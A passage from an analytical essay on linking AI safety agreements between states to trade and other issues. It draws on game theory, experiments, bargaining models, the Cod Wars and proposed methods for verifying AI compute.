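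Game theorists have studied this problem since at least the late 1980s. Much of their work allows only threats that the parties would not agree to abandon when the time came to carry them out. *Coalitions and Recurrent Negotiation in Multilateral Relational Contracts* (Miller and Watson, 2025) applies a version of this requirement to a group of states that make an agreement, such as a climate treaty, and try to influence others outside it. This preliminary paper finds that the group cannot motivate outsiders with rewards or punishments that extend beyond its next chance to renegotiate. If the group renegotiates in every period, it has to pay outsiders directly to do anything that isn't already in their interest. Future threats work better when chances to renegotiate come less often.

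Members can still use future rewards and punishments to motivate one another. This is easier if the punishment transfers value from the violator to the other members instead of destroying it, because they then have less reason to call it off. For example, Arden's threat to put a special tariff on Brevia's goods, which would raise revenue for Arden, may be more believable than a threat to end all trade. But Arden might come to prefer the revenue to Brevia's compliance, much as a member paid for its silence prefers the payment.

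States therefore face a trade-off. A link they can drop at any time does little to deter a safety breach, but a link rigid enough to deter one also lets a trade dispute spread to safety cooperation.

### A test with paired games

Montez and colleagues tested the theory with 436 students in Lausanne, who played two versions of the prisoner's dilemma side by side. In both, mutual cooperation earned each player 135 points a round and mutual defection 60. A student who defected while the other cooperated earned 216 in the "hard" game but only 144 in the "easy" one, and the other student earned 45 in either game. Defecting on a cooperator thus gained a student 81 points in the hard game and 9 in the easy game, while each later round of mutual defection lost them 75 in either. Under the condition above, sustaining cooperation requires a discount factor of at least 0.52 in the hard game, 0.11 in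 the easy game and 0.38 when the two are linked.

Some students played both games with the same partner, and others played each game with a different partner. Each match lasted at least three rounds and then continued with a probability of 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, depending on the group. The 0.5 probability was crucial because, in theory, it allows cooperation in both games when students have a single partner, but only in the easy game when they have separate partners.

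Average cooperation was about the same with one partner as with two at every probability of continuing, but the pattern was different. The table shows how often pairs reached mutual cooperation when that probability was 0.5.

| Mutual cooperation in | Same partner | Different partners |
|---|---|---|
| Both games | 24% | 14% |
| One game only | 18% | 33% |
| Neither game | 58% | 53% |

Students with a single partner did link the games. Among those who had cooperated in both games and then saw a defection in one, 25% defected in both in the next round, compared with 15% of those with separate partners. Another 30% kept cooperating in both, compared with 17% of those with separate partners. So playing with one partner made some students harsher and others more forgiving, and fewer treated the two games separately.

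A second experiment, with 128 new students, strengthened the link between the games. Players saw the result of the hard game before choosing in the easy one, so they could punish a defection within the same round. This lowers the minimum discount factor for cooperation in both games to 0.06. Cooperation in the hard game rose to 59% with a single partner, significantly more than with separate partners, but overall cooperation still did not differ significantly. With one partner, cooperation occurred in both games 41% of the time, against 23% with separate partners, but it also failed in both more often, at 49% against 40%.

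This second experiment also produced the closest parallel to a minor dispute ending cooperation on a harder issue. Laferrière and colleagues' online appendix covers players who had just cooperated successfully in the hard game and whose partner then defected in the easy one. In the next round, about half of those who played both games with the same partner defected in the hard game, compared with about a quarter of those who had a different partner for each game.

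None of the probabilities in these experiments fell between 0.11 and 0.38, the range in which theory predicts that linking destroys cooperation. The failures occurred where linking should have helped or made no difference. Montez and colleagues call it a conundrum that players did not separate the games when linking went badly. Players with one partner did no better in the second half of the experiment than those with two. The published version, *Multigame Contact* by Laferrière, Montez and colleagues (2024), describes linkage as a double-edged sword. In their slides, Laferrière and colleagues say the findings challenge the idea that linking independent policy issues cannot harm global cooperation.

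The experiments are weak evidence of how governments would behave, because the subjects were students playing anonymously for small sums. Governments can talk to each other and employ people to think about the consequences. The experiments are better evidence against the assumption that people will naturally use a link only where it helps.

The stakes were also the same for both players, whereas states often care about different things. *Spheres of Influence in Multigame Contact*, by Catherine Roux, a member of the same team, describes experiments in which each player had more at stake in a different game and could concede in the one that mattered more to the other. Players with a single partner then did achieve the gains that theory predicts. This resembles the earlier exchange of inspections for computing time, and it suggests that linkage may be safer when each side concedes what the other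 values most than when it is used as a general threat.

### Simulated players who forgive

Computer simulations have given more encouraging results. In *Evolving cooperation in multichannel games*, Donahue, Hauser and colleagues (2020) simulated a population of 50 players who all played two games with one another. Cooperating lowered a player's own payoff by 1 in either game and raised the other player's by 5 in the first game and 3 in the second. At first, every player always defected. They then copied others who were doing better and occasionally tried a new strategy at random.

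In one version, players could respond to a defection only in the game where it happened. In the other, they could respond in either game or both. The figures are averages over 1,000 simulations.

| Cooperation rate | Games separate | Games linked |
|---|---|---|
| First game (benefit 5) | 74.1% | 87.2% |
| Second game (benefit 3) | 37.5% | 64.4% |

Linking the games helped most in the second game, where cooperation was harder to sustain, without reducing cooperation in the first. Successful players responded to a defection in one game by cooperating less often in both, but they did not stop cooperating permanently, which a grim trigger strategy would require.

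Their punishments could be quite mild. A player who defects in the second game saves a cost of 1. If the games are separate, the other player has to withhold the benefit of 3 at least a third of the time to cancel out that saving. If the games are linked, the other player can forgive the defection in the second game and instead withhold the first game's benefit of 5 a fifth of the time. Arden, for example, could answer a late inspection report with a small, temporary trade measure, without changing the inspections.

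Donahue and colleagues also allowed players to take their own last move into account. Many then adopted a rule of cooperating in all games if the two players' choices had matched in every game of the previous round, and defecting in all of them otherwise. If two players follow this rule and one defects in a single game by mistake, both defect in every game in the next round. Their choices then match, so both cooperate in every game in the round after that.

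These results depend on the very favourable assumption that the simulated games go on forever and players do not discount the future. This makes d in effect 1, so the results do not cover the range in which linkage destroys cooperation. The players also had far more opportunity to learn than any government has. Once linked cooperation had taken hold, displacing a successful strategy took more than 18,000 random new strategies on average, compared with about 1,000 when the games were separate.

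Linkage was also slightly harmful in some games where players could cooperate without any threat. In a coordination game, each player wants to cooperate as long as the other does, so they don't need repeated interaction to sustain cooperation. Some safety work may be like this. If two states each benefit from a shared procedure for reporting incidents as long as the other uses it too, they would gain little by tying it to trade.

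### When one side might win

All these threats work only if the parties will still need each other in the future. If they know which round will be the last, neither has a reason to cooperate in it, because no punishment can follow. Since both will defect in the last round anyway, a breach in the round before it can't be punished either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Lipson's *International cooperation in economic and security affairs* notes in a footnote that in the single-round case, future payoffs are worth zero and defection is always the best individual strategy.

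Advanced AI might create a last round by giving one state a decisive lead, one so large that the state no longer needs its rivals' cooperation or fears their retaliation. Nobody would know the date in advance, so cooperation would not have to unravel from a fixed end point, but the possibility of a last round would lower the discount factor.

Suppose each state values next year at 0.9 of this year and sees a 60% chance that neither side will gain a decisive lead before then. The discount factor is then 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The linked agreements in the helpful case need about 0.56, so they fail: the total loss from punishment is worth only 4.7 today, less than the gain of 5 from cheating. Trade alone needs only 0.25 and would have held, so by linking the two agreements to save the one on safety, the states would lose the trade agreement as well.

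This example illustrates the effect, but its result is too sensitive to the exact numbers to support a forecast. A 62% chance of continuing would have been enough to save both agreements. The result also depends on how quickly a state can respond. If Arden detects a breach within a month, the relevant risk is that the race ends in that month, which is much less likely than it ending within a year. This assumes that members can detect breaches, which is a serious problem when training is secret.

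A breach is more worrying if it could itself produce the lead, because secret training would then offer a larger gain and also reduce the chance that anyone could punish it. A threat to end trade would do little to deter a state that expects to be able to dictate the terms of trade afterwards.

On the other hand, rivals may expect many further rounds, because they doubt that any lead will be decisive or expect the other side to catch up. Their expectations determine whether they cooperate. Even a single race to a powerful system would involve many decisions. Lipson cites work by R. Harrison Wagner showing that cooperation can arise in a game played only once if the players make an indefinite sequence of moves within it. Two states could cooperate in this way by each revealing a little of their work at a time and stopping if the other stops, without assuming that their rivalry will last forever.

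The effect of linkage also depends on what a decisive lead would end. If it ended only the competition in AI, the states would still trade, and the discount factor for trade could remain at 0.9. Losing trade worth 3 a year would then be worth 27 today, far more than the gain of 5 from breaching both agreements. In that case, linking safety to trade would be most useful when the AI race was likely to be short, because the states would still have future trade to lose after the race ended. If the lead also gave one state power over everything else, linkage to trade would not have this advantage.

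The political scientist James Fearon has argued that when states expect to deal with each other for a long time, they also have more reason to hold out for better terms before they agree to cooperate.

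## Withholding a contribution to win an unrelated concession

A state that has not yet joined an agreement can hold out for better terms by refusing to sign. A member that has already joined can do much the same by withholding its contribution, as Brevia does when it suspends inspections over Arden's steel tariff. The argument that this works has five premises:

1. Brevia is able to hold back its contribution.
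2. The other members need the contribution and cannot replace it soon.
3. Holding it back costs Brevia less than the concession is worth.
4. The other members believe this.
5. They therefore either make the concession or see the common effort suffer.

### Where the argument can fail

Brevia can hold back only what it has not already handed over. It cannot recall published research or last year's budget payment, but it can stop next year's payment or refuse visas to inspectors. Domestic politics may also limit what its government can withhold. If Brevia's AI companies need the inspectors' approval to sell abroad, they will lobby hard against suspending inspections.

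The others may also be able to manage without Brevia. They can replace its money fairly easily and its engineers with more difficulty, but only Brevia can give them access to a data centre on its territory. Given a year or two, they might find other ways to get some of the information that access would provide, so Brevia's leverage may shrink as the dispute goes on.

The most serious objection is that Brevia faces the same danger as everyone else, so it harms itself by weakening the inspectorate. *All or Nothing* (2009), Urpelainen's dissertation on international bargaining, makes the related point that states cannot threaten to punish each other with severe cuts to a public good, because they would collectively lose too much.

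How much this objection matters depends on the parties' costs and benefits. Suppose that Brevia's contribution costs it 2 a year and reduces expected harm from AI accidents by 5 a year for Brevia and by 12 for the others, split equally between Arden and Corland. Lifting the tariff would be worth 2 to Brevia and would cost Arden 3. If Brevia refused to contribute for good, it would save 2 a year and lose 5, leaving it 3 a year worse off. It would lose more in the first year than it would gain from having the tariff lifted, so Arden has little reason to take the threat seriously.

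Brevia would lose much less by delaying than by leaving. It would lose 0.25 a month, so a concession worth 2 would make up for a delay of up to eight months. Arden would lose 0.5 a month, and after six months it would have lost as much as it would by lifting the tariff. Brevia can therefore credibly threaten a delay even though it cannot credibly threaten to leave.

The calculation changes if Brevia thinks the danger is small. Suppose it believes its contribution saves it only 1 a year. The table compares each choice with contributing throughout and getting no concession.

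| Brevia's choice | If it thinks it saves 5 a year | If it thinks it saves 1 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse for good | Loses 3 a year | Gains 1 a year |
| Delay eight months and get nothing | Loses 2 | Gains about 0.7 |
| Delay eight months and get the concession | Breaks even | Gains about 2.7 |

If Brevia doubts the danger, it expects to be better off refusing to contribute even without a concession, so its threat to withhold is easy to believe. Its promise to resume is hard to believe because it would still expect to lose 1 a year by contributing, and a single concession worth 2 would offset its losses for only two years. Arden would need to offer a concession that it could later withdraw, such as a tariff cut that lapses if inspections stop.

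Brevia loses 0.25 for each extra month of delay, in exchange for a chance to gain 2. Even when the danger worries Brevia, it should continue only if it sees at least a one in eight chance that Arden will concede that month.

These figures also treat a possible catastrophe as a steady yearly loss. A saving of 5 a year could mean a 5% lower chance each year of a loss of 100. An eight-month delay would then add about a 3.3% chance of that loss, which a government might accept because the catastrophe probably wouldn't happen. If a near-accident convinced everyone that the danger was twice as great, Brevia would lose about 0.67 for each month of delay, and the same concession would make up for only three months. Greater alarm therefore tends to shorten a holdout, but only if Brevia shares it.

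Arden also has to judge whether Brevia is bluffing, since Brevia has an obvious reason to exaggerate how long it can wait. Arden would lose 6 from a year's suspension and 3 from lifting the tariff. If Brevia will either hold out for a year or give up at once, Arden should concede when it thinks the year-long holdout is more likely than not.

The last premise also leaves out some of Arden's options. Arden could retaliate, or refuse because giving in would invite another demand next year. Corland loses as much from the suspension as Arden but has no steel tariff to lift. It can only press Arden to give in, press Brevia to end the suspension, or offer one of them something of its own.

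### Why patient states hold out longer

Fearon argues in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) that states must choose among many possible agreements before they can enforce one. The prospect of a long future helps them enforce an agreement, as the repeated-game condition shows, but it also makes them bargain harder over the terms because they will have to live with them for longer.

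Suppose lifting the tariff would be worth 0.2 a year to Brevia indefinitely. If Brevia discounts the future by 10% a year, the concession is worth 0.2/0.10 = 2 today. If Brevia is more patient and discounts by only 5%, the concession is worth 4. Brevia still loses 0.25 for each month of delay, so it could hold out for sixteen months instead of eight.

Fearon models this as a war of attrition. Two states can agree on either of two deals, each prefers a different one, and both pay a cost for every year without a deal. The state that gives in first gets its less preferred deal. If neither gives in at once, the average wait is

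s / (r × (1 + c₁ + c₂ − s))

where s is the yearly difference between a state's better and worse deal, c₁ and c₂ are the two states' yearly costs of having no deal, and r is the yearly discount rate. Either deal produces a total benefit of 1 a year. With s = 1, costs of 5 each and a discount rate of 10%, the average wait is one year, and the states reach agreement within a year about 63% of the time. At a discount rate of 5%, the average wait doubles to two years. The same game has other outcomes in which one side gives in sooner.

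Waits can be much longer when each state knows only its own losses from delay. In Fearon's example, these losses lie between 1 and 2 a year. At a discount rate of 10%, a state that loses 2 a year gives in immediately, one that loses 1.5 holds out for about four years, and one that loses 1.1 holds out for about seventeen. A state with low losses has to wait to prove its resolve, because a state with high losses could make the same claims but would lose too much by waiting as long.

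The model is mainly about new agreements, but Fearon notes that it also fits attempts to renegotiate an existing one after a party has stopped cooperating. Brevia's suspension is close to this case, although Brevia wants a change in trade policy rather than in the inspection rules.

Fearon finds signs of such behaviour in trade and arms talks. In the Kennedy Round of trade negotiations, governments made the key concessions only in 1967, just before the American negotiators' authority from Congress expired. U.S. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wrote in a 1955 memo that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up the resulting bargaining power for little in return. Fearon sees this as a decision to bear the costs of an arms race in the hope that the Soviet Union would give in first. The political scientist Matthew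 Evangelista instead concluded that most American officials preferred the race to any agreement they could get. The memo fits Fearon's view well, but he presents his evidence only as a preliminary assessment.

His result also depends on there being only two possible deals. If states can propose any compromise and know each other's costs, standard models predict immediate agreement, although uncertainty about costs can still cause delays. Urpelainen explains that some disputes are hard to split because half the prize has much less than half the value of the whole. If half of a small island is worth only a quarter as much as the whole island, both states would prefer an even chance of winning all of it to splitting it. A dispute over steel may be easier to settle because Arden could cut its tariff by half.

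### Members that the others cannot leave out

A state that holds out in talks among many states risks being left behind. France and Germany threatened to form their own free trade area when they got stuck in talks with Britain over the Single European Act, a treaty to deepen the European common market. Fearon notes that this risk makes holding out less attractive, but only for states that are not essential to the deal.

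If a hundred members fund a research programme equally and one leaves, the others can replace its money by paying about 1% more each. In a weakest-link effort such as inspection, extra spending elsewhere cannot make up for one country that refuses inspectors, so a small state can have as much leverage as a large one.

However, Brevia would also lose much more in such a case. Suppose that Arden, Brevia and Corland make equal contributions, that these save Brevia 15 a year and the other two a combined 36, and that Brevia's withdrawal destroys all of this benefit. By suspending its contribution, Brevia would save its annual cost of 2 but lose 15, a net loss of about 1.1 a month. A concession worth 2 would make up for less than two months of delay. Arden and Corland would together lose 3 a month, which would press them to settle quickly. The most dangerous member is one that doubts the danger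 from AI, because its withdrawal would do just as much damage and it thinks it has little to lose.

A unanimity rule can give every member this kind of leverage. The others cannot replace a missing vote, and a member that withholds its vote loses only the benefits of the decision. Brevia could block the inspectorate's next budget over a dispute about steel as easily as over one about inspections.

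But unanimity also protects members. In Urpelainen's model of talks among several states, rival groups that link issues opportunistically can leave every state worse off, which cannot happen under unanimity. A majority rule would stop Brevia from blocking the budget, but it would also let Arden and Corland strike a deal at Brevia's expense.

### Exchange, blackmail and Nixon's textile deal

Oye distinguishes linkage as exchange from linkage as blackmail by what a state would do without a deal. In an exchange, the state offers to forgo an action it would otherwise take in its own interest if others compensate it. In blackmail, it threatens to act against its own interest unless others compensate it. Stein similarly separates linkage that rests on a threat from linkage that both sides want.

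By this test, Brevia is blackmailing Arden if contributing saves Brevia 5 a year, because it would contribute anyway. If contributing saves it only 1, Brevia is asking for compensation for a real loss. Arden hears the same demand in both cases, and if Brevia takes the danger seriously, it has a reason to pretend that it doesn't. The test also doesn't account for Brevia's earlier promise to contribute. Even if Brevia sincerely doubts the danger, it is asking for a concession in return for keeping its word.

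In a well-known case of linkage by a powerful state, President Richard Nixon used the return of Okinawa, a Japanese prefecture that the United States had occupied, to limit Japanese textile exports. Musgrave (2010), in *Entangling Alliances*, explains that Nixon sought these "voluntary" limits from 1969 to 1972, against the advice of the State Department and his own economic advisers, and got them through this linkage. Taiwan, Hong Kong and South Korea posed a similar threat to American textile firms, and Nixon had similar leverage over them, but he refused to link trade to security in those cases. Leverage alone therefore does not explain when a government will use it.

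Musgrave argues that an American president can decide which issues go into a package and will link them when this serves the president's own aims. In his model, the president makes a proposal that either Congress or a foreign government can veto. For example, suppose policy on each of two issues runs from 0 to 1. On both, the foreign government wants 0, Congress wants 1 and the president wants 0.5. Current policy is 0.75 on one issue and 0.25 on the other. Congress would veto a move from 0.75 to 0.5, and the foreign government would veto a move from 0.25 to 0.5. If the president proposes both moves together, the overall distance between policy and what each of them wants falls from about 0.79 to 0.71. Both accept, and the president gets exactly what he wants on both issues.

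This model leaves nobody worse off than under the status quo, so it describes an exchange, although the president designed the exchange for his own benefit. Musgrave nevertheless says that Nixon forced Japan to accept an unpalatable deal. Whether it was blackmail depends on what Nixon would have done about Okinawa if Japan had refused. If he would have returned it anyway, he was demanding a concession for something Japan was already going to get.

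Evidence on how often states use such pressure is mixed. Musgrave cites research by Michael Tomz that found little support for the idea that creditors get governments to repay debts by threatening their trade. He also cites evidence that the United States used its position in international organisations to buy support from temporary members of the UN Security Council. Fear of coercion may also prevent agreements from forming. In another of Urpelainen's models, linking public goods to trade sanctions lets powerful states enforce exploitative agreements, so weak states stay away from the talks. He suggests this is one reason states have almost always relied on reciprocity within an issue to enforce cooperation on public goods.

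### Iceland, NATO and the Cod Wars

Between 1952 and 1976, Iceland and Britain had four disputes, known as the Cod Wars, over how far from its coast Iceland could restrict foreign fishing. Both countries belonged to NATO. Iceland had no armed forces, but its territory was valuable to the alliance. According to the U.S. State Department's *Report by the NSC Planning Board*, in 1960 it provided an air base, a communications link and a key part of NATO's early warning system. Fishing limits had little to do with defence, so the disputes are a useful test of whether a member can use a shared commitment as leverage on an unrelated issue.

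Iceland had already discovered that its base at Keflavik was valuable in negotiations. *To the Edge of Nowhere* (Jóhannesson, 2004) describes how Iceland's parliament called in 1956 for American forces to leave. They stayed after the Soviet Union invaded Hungary and the United States lent Iceland money. Historians disagree about how much the loan mattered. When Iceland obtained more Western loans the next year, an exasperated official at the U.S. National Security Council asked whether Iceland was blackmailing the United States.

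*The Cod and the Cold War* (Guðmundsson, 2006) recounts the fishing disputes in detail. Iceland's threats over its role in NATO were most prominent in the last three disputes.

| Dispute | Pressure from Iceland | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 12-mile limit, 1958–61 | Ministers threatened to leave NATO and expel American forces if Britain sent its navy | Britain sent its navy, but later accepted the limit largely on the terms Iceland had proposed in 1958 |
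| 50-mile limit, 1972–73 | The government opened a review of the base agreement and threatened to break off relations with Britain | Britain withdrew its warships and agreed to a catch limit of 130,000 tons a year for two years |
| 200-mile limit, 1975–76 | The government broke off relations with Britain, and public demands to leave NATO and close the base grew | Thirty British trawlers could fish for six months, after which British fishing there ended |

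Steinsson, who reviewed the research on the Cod Wars, judges that Iceland essentially won all four disputes, though it did not get everything it asked for. In 1961 Iceland promised not to extend its limits again unilaterally and accepted that either country could take later disputes to the International Court. In 1973 Britain still refused to recognise the 50-mile limit.

The threat to NATO seems to have mattered most in 1961. The British foreign secretary, Alec Douglas-Home, defended the settlement by saying that NATO's position in the North Atlantic was more important than the trawler owners' interests. Jóhannesson quotes Patrick Reilly, a British negotiator, who believed that Iceland would leave NATO and remove the American base if the Royal Navy returned. Reilly called this "political blackmail". NATO's secretary general, Paul-Henri Spaak, also called it blackmail and thought giving in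 would be a grave mistake, however valuable Iceland was.

Britain controlled the concession, but the United States and other allies would have suffered much of the harm, so Iceland needed them to press Britain. NATO made decisions unanimously, so Britain could block any formal action against itself, and the secretary general could only try to persuade it. In 1973, Secretary General Joseph Luns got Britain to withdraw its warships on condition that Iceland's prime minister came to London for talks. Researchers disagree about the American role. Vasquez and Owsiak (2025), in *The 1971–1973 Cod War*, say that both NATO and the United States pressed Britain to concede, while Guðmundsson finds that the United States urged both sides to be cautious and applied no pressure. He agrees that the United States did press Britain in 1976.

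By then, Britain had other reasons to give way. Countries were about to accept 200-mile limits as a general rule, and Guðmundsson considers this the obvious reason for Britain's surrender. Naval protection was also expensive and not very effective. Steinsson notes that trawlers were safe only in small guarded zones, which limited their catch. Prime Minister Harold Wilson and his foreign secretary, James Callaghan, told the West German chancellor that the allies were overestimating Iceland's importance. The threat to NATO may have hastened the settlement, but Britain would probably have had to accept the new limit soon anyway.

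There was good reason to doubt that Iceland would carry out its threat. Britain defied the threat in 1958 by sending warships as soon as the 12-mile limit took effect, and Iceland stayed in NATO. Jóhannesson thinks "blackmail" is too strong a word for Iceland's attitude to the base, because most Icelanders sincerely felt that they needed American protection. Icelandic politicians objected when the United States planned to withdraw its ground troops in the late 1950s and its fighter aircraft in the early 1960s. *How Should the US Treat Greenland*, from the think tank CEPA, adds that the base often provided nearly 10% of Iceland's national income. After the government threatened to close the base in 1973, about one in four Icelanders signed a petition to keep it.

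The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that when President Nixon met Iceland's leaders in May 1973, he asked them to consider how much acting against the base would hurt Iceland as well as the alliance. He also insisted that fishing and NATO were separate issues, although less than two years earlier he had obtained the textile limits by linking them to Okinawa. Earlier in the meeting, Iceland's prime minister had said that public opinion was turning against the United States and that, as a politician, he had to act on it.

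The prime minister's remark points to a more believable kind of threat, in which a government says it may lose control of events. In 1960, an earlier Icelandic prime minister, Ólafur Thors, told his British counterpart that he agreed with him but that the communists would take over if he gave in. Jóhannesson says Iceland's pro-Western parties exaggerated this danger, but it had some basis. Guðmundsson finds that the government lacked the votes in parliament for a compromise proposed that year. The allies could therefore believe that Iceland might leave NATO even if its leaders didn't want to.

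Iceland also used measures it could easily reverse. In June 1973 it invoked a clause of its defence agreement with the United States to begin a review of the base. In his *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, Henry Kissinger warned Nixon that the review could, at worst, lead to the removal of American forces, whose work included tracking Soviet submarines. That September, Iceland's aviation authorities stopped providing ground services to British military aircraft. Like Brevia's delay, these steps put pressure on the allies without committing Iceland to leave. The fishing dispute ended temporarily in October. The base talks later ended with an agreement that Kissinger told President Gerald Ford assured the base's continued operation.

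The stakes also favoured Iceland. In the early 1950s, fish made up more than 90% of its exports, whereas in Britain the dispute mattered mainly to the fishing ports around the Humber. Giving way would do Britain fairly little harm, so even a small chance of losing Iceland's contribution to NATO was a reason to settle. A demand for something that Britain valued as much as Iceland valued fish would have been a much harder test of the tactic.

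Iceland never left NATO or closed the base, but the disputes still weakened the common defence. Guðmundsson estimates that the disputes of the 1970s tied up 20 to 30 British frigates that were supposed to be ready to meet a Soviet threat. Britain also used patrol aircraft meant for watching Soviet forces to track Icelandic coastguard vessels.

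## How verification limits or spreads a dispute

Everyone could see whether Iceland's base was open, but outsiders find it much harder to see whether a laboratory has trained a model it promised not to train. When compliance is hard to see, an unrelated quarrel can damage an agreement even if no member withholds anything, because it makes partners more likely to interpret an ambiguous signal as cheating.

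### The same alarm in calm times and during a quarrel

Suppose Arden monitors Brevia's data centres for secret training by comparing their power use with the work Brevia has declared. The monitoring system raises an alarm 80% of the time when Brevia is cheating and 10% of the time when Brevia is complying, perhaps because of a cooling fault.

In calm times, Arden thinks there is a 5% chance that Brevia is cheating. In 1,000 such situations, Brevia would be cheating in 50, and the monitor would catch 40 of them. In the other 950, Brevia would be complying, but the monitor would still give 95 false alarms. Only 40 of the 135 alarms would be real, so by Bayes' rule an alarm should raise Arden's estimate from 5% to about 30%.

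Then the steel dispute begins, and Arden raises its estimate to 20%. Now 160 of 240 alarms would be real, or 67%.

| Arden's estimate that Brevia is cheating | Before the check | After an alarm | After a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm relations | 5% | 30% | 1% |
| During the quarrel | 20% | 67% | 5% |

If Arden suspends cooperation whenever it thinks Brevia is more likely than not to be cheating, an alarm leads to a suspension once Arden's estimate of that chance before the alarm is above 11%. During the quarrel, Arden would stop cooperating on evidence that would lead it to ask Brevia for an explanation in a calm year.

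Whether Arden should be more suspicious during a quarrel depends on the quarrel. A state that expects the whole relationship to collapse has less to lose by cheating, so some extra suspicion can be reasonable. But a steel tariff may be weak evidence of secret training. If the true chance of cheating is still 5%, Arden would be suspending cooperation over an alarm when 70% of such alarms are false. A long quarrel also allows more time for false alarms. With monthly checks, a fully compliant Brevia would have a 72% chance of setting off at least one in a year.

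Verification can also limit the damage from a quarrel. A clean result lowers Arden's estimate of the chance of cheating from 20% to 5%, its level before the quarrel. Without a monitor, the estimate would stay at 20%. After an alarm during the quarrel, a clean result from a second, independent check would lower the estimate from 67% to 31%. A more accurate monitor would make the quarrel matter less. If false alarms occurred only 1% of the time, the probability of cheating after an alarm would be 81% in calm times and 95% during the quarrel, so Arden would probably respond the same way in both cases.

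### Punishment when nobody has cheated

Cooperation can break down temporarily even when the members know that nobody has cheated. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) shows this for a cartel, a group of firms that restrict their output to keep prices high. Each firm sees the market price but not how much the others produce or how strong demand is, so a low price could mean that a firm has broken the agreement or that customers are buying less.

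The firms agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price falls below it, they all abandon their production limits for a fixed period and then resume them. In the model, each firm prefers to keep to the agreement and the others know this, so a low price only ever reflects weak demand. The firms carry out the punishment anyway, because if they excused low prices, each would gain by producing more than its share and the agreement would fail.

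These price wars hold the cartel together, though an observer might take them as a sign that it keeps collapsing. In Green and Porter's example, a price war starts about once a year and lasts ten weeks. The example's numbers are close to Porter's estimates for American rail freight in the 1880s.

The same scheme could work in the two-state inspectorate, where cheating brings a gain of 1 and cooperation is worth 1 a year to each state. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the states check once a year with a monitor that catches 80% of violations. After any alarm, both stop contributing for a fixed number of years.

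| False alarms | Shortest break that deters cheating | Average time between breaks | Share of years without cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 years | 100 years | 2% |
| 10% | 2 years | 10 years | 17% |
| 20% | 4 years | 5 years | 44% |

With 10% false alarms, each state loses about 1.46 in today's terms from a two-year break. Cheating raises the chance of an alarm from 10% to 80%, so the expected loss from cheating is about 1.02, just above the gain of 1. With 20% false alarms, cheating adds less to the chance of an alarm. The states also lose less from a break, because further false alarms would soon have interrupted their cooperation anyway. Breaks therefore have to be longer to deter cheating, and the extra false alarms also make them more frequent.

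A dispute makes such a scheme harder to run. Brevia may mistake an agreed two-year break for retaliation over steel, and Arden may use an ambiguous alarm as an excuse to stay away longer. The cartel avoids some of these problems by fixing the trigger and the length of the punishment in advance. Members of a safety agreement could likewise decide, before any dispute arises, which readings count as an alarm and which second check must follow.

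Green and Porter acknowledge that their assumptions are quite restrictive. One is that the firms cannot single out a suspect and punish it alone. Inspectors who get an alarm at a data centre at least know whose data centre it is, so the parties to a safety agreement may be able to respond more narrowly than the members of a cartel.

### What a member can quietly under-supply

Some AI commitments are much easier to check than others. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) compares the resources that go into large AI systems by how specialised they are and how much physical space they occupy. High-end chips have few other uses and fill large data centres, which makes them easier to check. Algorithms and datasets occupy very little space, and skilled researchers fall somewhere in between. The table uses similar reasoning to rank the commitments that a safety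 agreement might contain, though these rankings are judgements rather than measurements.

| Commitment | What outsiders can check | How easily a member can under-supply it unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Declaring computing power | The number and location of chips | With difficulty, though it may claim that some chips are lost |
| Not exceeding a limit on training runs | Records of chip use, power readings and repeats of declared work | With some difficulty, by spreading a run over many small sites |
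| Evaluations of models | Whether testers had the right model and ran the agreed tests | Fairly easily, by making little effort to find dangerous behaviour |
| Incident reports | What staff, users or intelligence agencies reveal | Easily, because silence may mean that nothing happened |
| Safety research | Budgets, staff numbers and computing time, but not the quality of the work | Easily, by assigning weaker staff or less useful projects |
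| Restraint inside a laboratory | Mainly what staff disclose | Easily, if few people know about the forbidden work |

During the steel dispute, Brevia could move its best safety researchers to other projects or report an incident three weeks late. Arden might suspect the reason but could not prove it. These tactics would suit Brevia if it wanted to retaliate quietly, but if it wanted a concession, it would need Arden to notice. It would then be more likely to withhold something visible, such as inspectors' access to a data centre.

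### Six ways to check

Baker and colleagues write that verifying large-scale computing requires confirming both that declared uses of AI chips are what the owner claims and that there are no undeclared uses, whether in known or hidden data centres. They describe six largely independent methods, each of which could in principle provide meaningful evidence alone. Together, the methods would cover one another's weaknesses.

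| Method | How it works | How ready it is | What the inspected party must provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record traces of their activity for confidential analysis | Some versions are common, but they are not yet secure enough | Access to the records and, if necessary, new chips |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted compare traffic between chips with declared work | Some could fit existing chips, but the analysis needs more research | Permission to install the devices |
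| Power meters and other sensors | Readings show how much computing took place, and a secure site repeats part of the declared work | Some could fit existing chips, but technical problems remain | Permission to install sensors, and stored data and code |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Could start soon, but their effectiveness is uncertain | Private contact with staff and protection for those who speak |
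| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies in what staff tell them | Could start soon, but some staff may lie successfully | Access to staff |
| National intelligence | Agencies collect information from people, communications and computer networks | Already in use, but its effectiveness is uncertain | Possibly nothing |

Whistleblowing requires more planning than the table shows. If only one engineer visited the inspectors, the employer would know who had spoken. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest that all relevant employees make visits of equal length. They admit that this may be impractical at the largest suppliers, two of which have around 100,000 employees each. Their working paper draws on existing research and 18 expert interviews, and has not been formally peer reviewed. It concludes that states could eventually verify compliance with confidence, but that it will probably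 remain possible to evade the technical methods until research makes substantial progress.

Inspectors could already use simpler methods, such as visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras to check that the chips stay there, according to Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024). Greater access can often make up for missing technology. Scher and Thiergart also favour limiting how much data can enter or leave a group of chips, for example 128 of them. The chips could still answer users' questions but could not efficiently join a large training run spread over many sites. Inspectors would need physical access to set this up but would not have to see any code.

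Most of the other methods they review need years of research. One exception is a secure processor beside each AI chip that would check the chip's work. They think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips.

An early agreement would thus depend heavily on visits and interviews, which a government can stop during a quarrel by refusing visas. Sensors and taps could keep collecting data unless the government removed them or cut their connections, and foreign intelligence services would continue their work during the dispute. Whistleblowing might decline even without an official decision, because engineers may be less willing to help a country that is hurting their own economy.

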